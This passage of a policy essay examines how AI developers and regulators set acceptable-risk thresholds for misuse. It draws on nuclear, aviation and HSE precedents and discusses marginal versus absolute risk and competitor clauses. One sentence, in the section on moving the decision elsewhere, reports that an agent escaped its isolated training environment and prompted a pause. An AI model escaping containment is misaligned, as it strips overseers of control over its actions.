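OpenAI still has a separate voluntary policy, its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of the company's approach, including practices that go beyond the law, when it published the new document in May. The framework is about much larger disasters, which cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that used only that definition would miss incidents that already count as catastrophic under Californian law.

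Anthropic more sharply separates its voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from legal compliance. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. According to a footnote, the company deals with statutory definitions, such as the one in SB 53, in separate compliance documents. Anthropic says this keeps the policy focused on the most serious risks instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation.

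Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the legal compliance document has some merit. If every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a penalty, lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones. Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that the company admits it cannot commit to following alone, and it might not have published them in a legally binding document. But a regulator enforcing SB 53 will look first at the compliance document. A stricter promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be much harder to enforce, although the ban on misleading statements still gives it some legal weight. OpenAI's two frameworks raise the same problem. Anyone judging a developer's thresholds should therefore read both documents and note which one contains each promise.

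### Proposals to move the decision elsewhere

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for someone other than the individual developer to set the limits, mainly because of competition. Anthropic had earlier committed to keeping its own risks at acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Its 2026 policy dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI makes a similar argument. It paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its isolated training environment, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

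Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports on a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in June. He wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for government power to "block or deter" the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe, but warns against overly broad powers. Quartz (2026) describes proposed penalties that would be tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations. These would deter a large company far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. Anthropic wanted state laws to remain in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

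*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines federal legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. The last two have little to do with misuse, but the first three would give outsiders much better evidence for judging whether a developer had crossed its thresholds.

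OpenAI's proposal is less specific. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

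That criticism is harsh, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards would be a real constraint if enforced. But perplexity is a poor measure of misuse risk. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Perplexity, like training compute, would be more useful for deciding which models need close examination.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plans have also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One obvious worry is that large companies can afford audits that would burden a small competitor. Exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does through its revenue test, would partly address this worry.

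A lack of testing capacity may be a more serious problem. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework that would require NIST's AI testing centre to evaluate models before release. Under the framework, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Even if the centre could block releases, it would have little basis for doing so without finishing its tests.

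The president can also veto any federal bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push the new Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Such a law might well resemble SB 53, requiring developers to publish and report but letting them set the risk limit themselves.

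Even the stronger proposals don't include a numerical risk threshold. Amodei would let the government block models that present "unacceptable risks", as quoted in the Arizona Daily Star, but an agency with that power would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

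## Choosing how much risk is unacceptable

No law fixes an acceptable probability of harm, so somebody has to choose one. Developers have said little about how they do this. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared their published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described their thresholds in words rather than numbers, and none explained how it had chosen them. Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have made such choices for decades, so their methods are a sensible place to start.

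### The form of the limit

In its basic form, a risk threshold limits the yearly probability of harm at or above some severity S:

P(harm of at least S in one year) ≤ p

Whoever sets the limit has to choose both the size of harm, S, and its highest acceptable probability, p. Existing laws suggest values for S, such as California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The limit also needs a time period, because a 1 in 1,000 chance each year adds up to about 1 in 100 over a decade.

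This form suits rare, severe harms. For harms that happen all the time, limiting the expected loss is more useful. To calculate the expected loss, multiply each possible loss by its probability and add the results. The $200 million a year in the invented ransomware profile is an expected loss.

Expected loss is a poor guide to catastrophes. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people has an expected loss of one death a year, the same as a hazard that kills one person every year. Few people would treat the two alike, since 1,000 deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and frighten a whole country. Expected loss also depends heavily on what fraction of attacks would be far deadlier, which nobody can estimate well. If one in a hundred such attacks killed a million people, those few would add ten expected deaths a year, far more than all the others together.

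Safety engineers often use a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, instead. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often events kill N or more people. The limit is a line, and the risk is unacceptable if its curve rises above that line at any point. A single pair of S and p is one point on such a line. Because the line covers a range of death tolls, a developer can't meet the limit for attacks that kill 1,000 people and ignore the chance of one that kills a million.

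### Limits in other industries

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants in the United States. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work in Great Britain and explained its limits in a 2001 policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The table shows their main figures alongside the one that American and European regulators use for airliners.

| Regulator | What the limit covers | Highest acceptable risk |
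|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulators | One kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| NRC | Prompt death of an average person near a reactor, from an accident there | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | Accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year |

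Regulators derived the aviation figure from the accident record. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The 100 was an arbitrary round number, but without it an engineer working on a single system would have had no limit to design to.

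The NRC set its limit on reactor risk by comparing it with the other dangers people face. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, a reactor may add at most 5 in 10 million to a neighbour's risk. NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* traces the safety goals to a 1986 policy statement and gives a matching limit for cancer deaths, 0.1% of the risk from other causes. Since deaths near a reactor are hard to predict, nuclear engineers also estimate how often the reactor core will be damaged, which happens earlier. According to NRC (2000), the commission's advisers had wanted to make a limit on core damage of 1 in 10,000 a year a fundamental goal. A capability threshold for AI is similar because it also applies to a step on the way to harm.

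HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of hazardous industrial plants stood next to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE adopted that level for other major industrial sites.

HSE's figure can be extended to larger accidents along an F-N line, but the resulting limit depends on how steep the line is. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer, so the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000 a year. With a slope of −2, which gives extra weight to large disasters, it would be 1 in 2 million. The choice between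 these slopes changes the limit twentyfold, and accident data cannot settle it. In the guidance, HSE noted that research had cast doubt on building such extra weight into the mathematics, and preferred to compare expected deaths.

British law also requires companies to keep reducing a risk that is already below the limit until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the leading case, which HSE cites, the court held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. In practice, a company has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's withdrawn guidance suggested that a company near the limit might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. HSE treats individual risks below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable and usually requires no further action on them.

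Suppose a developer estimates that its model adds $40 million a year to ransomware losses, and that better monitoring would cut this to $30 million. If the regulator's multiple were three, the developer would have to buy the monitoring at any price up to $30 million a year, three times the losses prevented, even if the model were already within a limit of $50 million. This duty probably reduces risk more than the limits do. HSE remarked that its limits for individuals "rarely bite", because risks in most industries are far below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000.

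In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind its limits.

### What does not carry over

When a developer blocks one way of misusing a model, attackers look for another, whereas making one part of a plant safer doesn't cause the other parts to fail more often. The developer also can't treat each attempt at misuse as independent, because once somebody publishes a method of getting round a filter, thousands of people can use it the same day. Aviation, too, handles attackers differently from broken parts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration concentrates on controlling access and screening staff to prevent misuse.

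There is also no record of failures. Aircraft fly so many hours that regulators soon find out if a design is much worse than its makers predicted. For an attack with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, decades without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right. HSE doubted that its criterion for 50 deaths would suit risks as different as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and deliberate attacks are even less like the risks the criterion was designed for.

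Limits on individual risk are little help in setting misuse thresholds. If a model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people in a country of 340 million, the average resident's yearly risk of death rises by about 1 in 3.4 billion, which is thousands of times below the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable. Almost any model would meet such a limit, so the limit has to apply to the event as a whole.

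A chemical company can usually satisfy HSE by following established good practice, which engineers have refined over many years. AI developers have much less established practice to follow, and safeguards that worked last year may fail against this year's attackers. They therefore have to rely more on a numerical limit than a chemical company does.

HSE's approach to planning applications carries over to AI models. It judges new housing near a chemical plant more strictly than existing housing, because refusing permission costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer. An unreleased model is in a similar position. Holding it back reduces the developer's revenue and deprives the public of some benefits, but once its weights are public, nobody can recall them. That is a good reason to set a stricter limit for releasing weights than for offering a service that the developer can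 switch off.

### Limits for the two invented profiles

The following limits are invented, like the profiles they belong to. Both apply to what one developer's model adds to the baseline.

- **Ransomware:** added losses of at most $50 million a year.
- **Biological attack by a novice:** added probability of at most 1 in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

The ransomware limit allows 25 successful attacks a year on top of the existing 100. The biological limit allows the yearly probability of a successful attack to rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. A model could cause that rise by increasing a novice's chance of success by a tenth, or by encouraging a few more people to try.

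Comparing a proposed limit with precedents is a good way to tell whether it is wildly wrong. The biological limit is ten times laxer than HSE's figure for a single industrial site, when that figure is extended to 1,000 deaths with a slope of −1. Over ten years, the biological limit allows a risk of about 1 in 1,000, the figure MIRI suggested for a whole deployment. It is reasonable to argue that this is too lax, although HSE's figure allows for there being many sites. A hundred sites at HSE's limit would together have an accident killing 50 or more people about once every 50 years.

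A developer can also compare the two limits with each other. The biological limit allows 0.1 expected deaths a year if each attack kills exactly 1,000 people. HSE's guidance valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which makes the expected loss about £165,000 a year, far less than the $50 million of ransomware losses. The biological limit is therefore much stricter in terms of expected loss. This is defensible if an attack might kill many more than 1,000 people, or if the public has good reason to fear mass death more than the same number of separate deaths. A developer that believed neither would have to explain why it tolerated so much more harm from ransomware.

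### Dividing the risk between developers

Suppose five developers each use the biological limit, and each model adds exactly the risk the limit allows. Together they add 5 in 10,000 a year, which raises the probability of an attack by half, from 10 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. If all five also use the ransomware limit, the $250 million a year they add more than doubles the original losses, even though every developer has complied with both limits.

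Adding the figures like this assumes that each model brings a separate risk. If the five are very similar, a novice who already uses one gains little from the other four, and the total may be closer to 1 in 10,000. But five models give an attacker five sets of safeguards to try, and only one has to fail. Attackers may also combine models with different strengths. Planning for the full sum seems prudent unless there is evidence of overlap.

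The alternative is to decide how much added risk society will accept from all developers together, such as 1 in 10,000, and divide it among them. There are several ways to do this.

An *equal split* gives each of the five developers 1 in 50,000. It is simple, but when a sixth developer arrives, everyone's share has to shrink unless the regulator has reserved some of the total.

A *split by use* gives a developer with half the users half the total acceptable risk. This makes sense for ransomware, since losses probably grow with the number of criminals using a model. It makes less sense for a biological attack, where a single user is enough. Splitting by use also favours companies that are already large.

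*Trading* would let a developer sell any part of its share that it doesn't need, as companies do with emission permits. Developers would then adopt the cheapest safeguards first. But emission permits work because inspectors can measure emissions, whereas a developer could create risk permits to sell by underestimating its own risk.

For now, the most practical approach may be for a regulator to divide the total acceptable risk once, using a cautious assumption about how many developers there will be, and turn each share into the same capability threshold for every developer. Aviation regulators did much the same when they assumed 100 possible failures. No regulator currently does this for AI, so a careful developer would have to account for the risk from its competitors itself.

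The same arithmetic applies within a company. If it sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each of ten catastrophic threats, it allows a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The company also has to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all its models together, because a separate limit for each model could allow more total risk with every release.

### Harms that are frequent or forbidden

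When hundreds of millions of people use a model, some of them will certainly use it for fraud, so it makes sense for the developer to limit how often this happens rather than the probability that it happens at all. The simplest such limit is a rate limit, which caps the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils.

The harm from misuse depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If people make 10 million attempts a year to get a model's help with fraud and 1% succeed, they get 100,000 useful answers. If attempts grow tenfold at the same success rate, they get a million. It is therefore better to limit the total harm first, as the hypothetical ransomware limit does, and then lower the permitted rate as attempts increase.

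Limiting the share of dangerous requests that a model answers is a poor way to prevent catastrophes. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set itself a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, according to the Future of Life Institute. At a rate of 1 in 20, someone who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. An extra answer does little harm if it helps someone write a fraudulent email, but one about a pathogen might give an attacker the information they were missing.

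Raman and colleagues, at a University of California, Berkeley research centre, include some of these everyday harms in their proposed thresholds. A model crosses their fraud threshold if it enables better strategies than existing ones for extracting sensitive information or cloning identities. This threshold would cover a model that enables a new kind of scam, but it could miss one that makes familiar scams much cheaper, which may be the larger problem. A limit on total losses would cover both.

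The right limit for sexual abuse imagery of children is a ban. Producing it is a serious crime in most countries, and no legitimate customer needs a model that can do so. The Berkeley proposal treats the threshold as crossed when a model complies with requests for such illegal content, with no acceptable quantity. Some attackers may still succeed under a ban, but it prevents the developer from accepting a certain number of cases a year and requires a correction for every confirmed case. Sexual imagery of real adults without their consent should also be banned, although this is harder to enforce because a model can't tell from a request whether the person agreed.

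Safety regulators also use bans. Britain outlawed 2-naphthylamine, an industrial chemical that causes cancer, because it was so hard to control that no precaution seemed reliable. Public feeling about who is at risk can also justify strict rules, even when the risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license providers of certain adventure activities for young people, although such deaths had been rare. HSE said this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that work with young people.

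Manipulation is the hardest of these harms to limit, because persuasion is legal and its effects build up slowly. Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold based on how far misinformation spreads and how many people engage with it, but they leave the percentages blank, and there is no agreed unit of harm to use instead. Until there is one, a developer can ban recognisable abuses, such as running networks of fake accounts, and track how often they occur.

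### Whether the estimates are good enough

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made a detailed case for risk thresholds in 2024. They argued that much of the danger from advanced AI comes from a few decisions by developers, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Companies were basing these decisions on what a model could do, without stating how much harm they would accept. But a dangerous ability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. Setting a limit on that harm gives a developer a reason to draw the line at one level of ability instead of another. It also lets the developer treat different threats consistently and compare itself with other industries. Under their proposal, as in the comments to NIST that Schuett co-wrote, developers would still base most release decisions on capability thresholds, at least until risk estimates improve.

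The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites the lack of a record of past failures and the possibility that models will fail in ways no one has seen before. If the estimates are mostly guesswork, a limit of 1 in 10,000 gives a false impression of precision and may tempt a developer to adjust its guesses until the model passes.

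One reply is that a developer can't avoid the estimate by leaving it out. If it releases a model that gives novices some help with biological weapons, but not "substantial" help, it has judged the resulting risk acceptable, even if it never wrote down a number. Raman and colleagues similarly describe capability tests as containing an implicit risk tolerance. If the developer does write down a number, other people can at least dispute it.

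Rough estimates can also be good enough in many cases. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A model with an estimated risk of 1 in 100 is clearly over the limit, and one at 1 in a million is clearly under it. Only estimates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are too close to the limit to tell. If the error could be a factor of 100, though, that range widens to between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, which probably includes most interesting cases. Errors that large are plausible for new kinds of biological attack. So the objection seems right about using a risk threshold to decide directly whether to release a model, but it is much weaker against using one to set a capability threshold.

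Raman and colleagues respond to uncertainty by aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds and leaning towards safety. They recommend acting when a model provides a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes severe. For models whose weights will be public, they suggest setting the threshold well below human expert ability, perhaps halfway to it. They would set some thresholds without counting safeguards, on the grounds that attackers can get round nearly all of them. They don't want to treat every measurable improvement as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason not to look for small ones.

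They also describe two ways to account for statistical error when comparing a test result with a threshold. A developer can require either the average estimate or the upper end of the plausible range to be below the threshold. Under the invented biological limit, a model with an average estimate of 1 in 20,000 and an upper estimate of 1 in 5,000 would meet the first requirement but not the second. The second requirement adds a safety margin and rewards developers for collecting better evidence. It works only if the range is realistic, since an overconfident assessor can meet it by making the range too narrow.

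Developers can use the Berkeley approach now, and its caution suits threats that could kill thousands of people. But it is vague. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same verdict, yet they define "substantial" only as greater than detectable. They also set their threshold for weapons conservatively because they lack reliable estimates of whether a novice could succeed, so it may hold back models that would have done little harm. An explicit p would not remove these problems, but it would show how much caution the developer had chosen, so anyone who thought that excessive could propose another figure.

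### Who has standing to choose

Technical experts are best placed to estimate a probability, but that gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Developers have the further problem that they profit from a release while the public bears most of the risk. HSE's limits reflect a similar concern, since the limit for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. Misuse of a model can also impose risk on people who never used it, such as someone killed in an epidemic that an attacker started with the model's help.

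*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, collected in autumn 2024. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They were concerned about conflicts of interest, and thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay under a limit. They also generally wanted limits that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, but did not agree on how to justify a particular limit. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they are, but some respondents still expressed doubts.

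Governments have the best claim to choose p, because they can be voted out and can consult the people at risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also considered regulators the most appropriate bodies to define risk thresholds. But a government may want its own companies to win a technological race, and an epidemic would spread beyond its borders. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would define thresholds for severe risks together. That would help with both problems, but no shared figure for p has become law.

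British safety regulation has a reasonable division of labour. The government and its regulator decide what risk is tolerable, after consulting the public. A company that creates a risk is legally responsible for controlling it, and needs HSE's consent before starting certain especially hazardous activities. For AI, an elected government could choose S and p, independent experts could check the estimates, and developers would have to show that their models were within the limit.

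Until a government does this, developers make the choice. A developer can still publish S, p and its reasons for choosing them before it tests a model, so that the people who would bear the risk have time to object.

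## Measuring risk in total or against what already exists

Whether a model passes can depend on whether a limit applies to its marginal risk or its absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to the baseline, and both invented limits apply to it. Absolute risk is the total risk from the model's use, including harm that attackers would have caused anyway with other tools.

Suppose that in the year after a model's release, criminals use it in 60 successful ransomware attacks, which cost the victims $120 million. Without the model, they would still have carried out 45 of those attacks with other tools. The model's absolute risk is $120 million a year, but its marginal risk is $30 million, the cost of the 15 attacks that would not have happened without it. The model would therefore meet a limit of $50 million a year only if the limit applied to marginal risk.

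Marginal risk usually makes more sense for a threat that already exists. Holding this model back would prevent 15 attacks, so the absolute figure greatly exaggerates what the developer could achieve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks, which AI makes worse but did not create. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well. Comparing people who have a model with people who don't is much more practical.

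Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung add that a limit should state the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In the invented profiles, a 10% increase in ransomware losses is $20 million a year, well within the limit, while a 10% increase in the probability of the biological attack equals the entire limit.

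### Which baseline

Marginal risk depends on what the assessor assumes attackers already have. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used.

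The main policies use quite different baselines. The U.S. AI Safety Institute compared a model with the alternatives an actor already has, so its baseline rises as that actor gets access to better models. Some developers prefer a baseline set at a fixed date, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

| | Baseline | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
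| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Alternatives available to the actor | Any threat profile |
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | Help for novices with known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic | Best AI models of 2023 | Help for well-resourced teams with novel chemical or biological weapons |
| Google | No generative AI | All its misuse thresholds |
| Meta | No general-purpose AI | Deciding which outcomes count as "net new" |

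The baselines also vary within a single company's policy. Anthropic gives a date for novel weapons but none for known ones. OpenAI's 2021 baseline applies to novices, and its threshold for cyberattacks refers to "existing bottlenecks" without a date. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. It therefore uses an old baseline to assess a model's capabilities and a current one to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

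Meta's baselines are similarly mismatched. In its cyberattack scenarios, Meta considers whether an attack would take significantly less money or time than it would without frontier AI. But it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If 20% of people can complete a task with textbooks and the internet, 50% with an existing model and 55% with the new one, the new model's uplift is 35 percentage points against the first group and 5 against the second. A reader who sees only "5 points" could easily conclude that AI makes little difference to the task.

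Researchers who build numerical risk models have mostly chosen pre-AI baselines, partly because there is a historical record. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past incidents and expert advice to estimate how often attacks happened without language models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does the same for ransomware and other cyberattacks, then estimates the risk if every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The difference between the two estimates is the marginal risk of AI as a whole, so a developer can't compare it directly with a risk limit for one model.

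A pre-AI baseline has two drawbacks, though they are less serious than the problem with a post-AI baseline. First, it becomes harder to reconstruct each year, because recent crime figures include crimes by people who already use AI, and testers will struggle to find volunteers who are used to working without it. Second, a new model that is no better than one anybody can already use might still cross OpenAI's threshold for novices, and withholding it would deprive legitimate users of the model without stopping many attackers.

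### How small increases add up

Suppose three developers release models one after another. Each developer uses the level of ransomware losses just before its release as the baseline, and each model raises those losses by 10%.

| Release | Losses before | Added by this model | Losses after | Total increase over $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $200 million | $20 million | $220 million | 10% |
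| Second | $220 million | $22 million | $242 million | 21% |
| Third | $242 million | $24.2 million | $266.2 million | 33.1% |

The hypothetical limit of $50 million is 25% of the original $200 million in losses. Each of the three models adds less than half the limit, so each passes on its own. But after the third release, total losses are 1.33 times the original figure. If the limit applies to all the models together, they exceed it by $16.2 million.

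With the moving baseline, the eleventh release would be the first to fail, because by then yearly losses would be about $519 million and another 10% would add more than $50 million. If the limit were a percentage, such as 25% per release, no release would ever fail. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, which is what a constant percentage increase produces. Real increases would be less regular, and better defences could bring losses down between releases, but the method includes no check on whether they do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that mature safety-critical industries usually judge risk against a stable baseline.

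Several developers can together exceed an acceptable total even with a fixed baseline. A moving baseline also hides the excess, because the third developer doesn't count the harm from the first two models.

Keeping the baseline at $200 million and limiting the total increase would reveal the problem at the third release, but it seems hard on the third developer. Its model adds $24.2 million, and the first two have already added $42 million of the $50 million allowed. Stopping the third release would also leave losses at $242 million. The third developer could strengthen its safeguards until its model adds no more than $8 million, or all three could strengthen theirs. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which would require the earlier developers to act too.

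The most sensible approach is to report how much a model increases risk compared with both today's tools and those available at a fixed date. The first figure shows what withholding this one model would achieve, and the second shows whether the total risk is still tolerable. Anthropic has promised something close to this. Its regular risk reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and it says it will acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is relatively small.

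### The competitor argument

A developer that holds back while others do not may reduce the total risk very little. For example, its safeguards might prevent $30 million a year in ransomware losses if no similar model existed. If a rival then released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, and most of the criminals switched to it and caused $27 million of losses a year, the first developer's safeguards would prevent only $3 million, although they would cost as much as before.

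Many companies allow for this argument. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI added its provision in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks, but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, once it has rigorously confirmed the facts and provided that:

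- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The provision could allow this, but Fortune's summary leaves out the conditions. These are real constraints, though the last one, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, is weaker than it looks. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 99%, OpenAI could go down to 60% and still meet it. The first condition, that risk not increase in a "meaningful" way, therefore matters most, and OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful". The risk acceptance procedure in OpenAI's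 Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for regulators, doesn't include the provision.

Google gives itself more freedom than OpenAI does. When it decides whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it can consider whether similar public models have weaker safeguards. If they do, its own release probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't require itself to announce the change or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

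Meta has moved somewhat in the other direction. Its 2025 framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, a second model with the same dangerous ability could never cross the threshold, because the first had already made the scenario possible. Since April 2026, the main test has been whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which two similar models can both do.

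Anthropic deals with competition by separating what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, its industry recommendation for novel biological weapons would probably require security strong enough to resist very capable thieves, including some states. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers. Anthropic fears that careless developers could overtake careful ones that pause, but acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

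If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need to approve it. This is a useful check, but Anthropic's managers could avoid it by concluding that absolute risk is low or that marginal risk played only a minor role.

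### Whether the least careful developer sets the standard

Critics think such clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, a second can lower its own to slightly above that level, and a third can then compare itself with the second. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline manufacturer or operator persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung worry that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

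Comparing a model with a competitor's is also difficult. A company has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not matter. Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge because companies keep some of them secret. Companies are likely to err towards whichever answer saves them money.

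*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. The post describes a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance. But marginal risk gives the right answer here, because the second laboratory nearly doubles the chance of a pandemic. Pointing to competitors' models justifies a release only if attackers would otherwise do the same harm with another model.

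A reply in the comments on *marginal risk is bs* gives an example that is harder to answer. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, or 96% if one developer withdraws. Each can truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points, although no sensible regulator would allow any of them to continue. Judging developers by marginal risk makes almost anything look acceptable when the total risk is already very high.

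One defender in the same discussion replied that developers don't generally justify their work by saying that they add little risk, but believe that their involvement improves the chances of a good outcome, for example through safety research. The original poster answered that the post was criticizing how institutions use marginal risk, regardless of what individual developers believe.

A more practical defence is that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first negative about Anthropic's change but came to see it more favourably. They argue that if the company had kept its promise to pause, with an exception for when competitors were careless, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also point out that Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguards.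 They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reporting.

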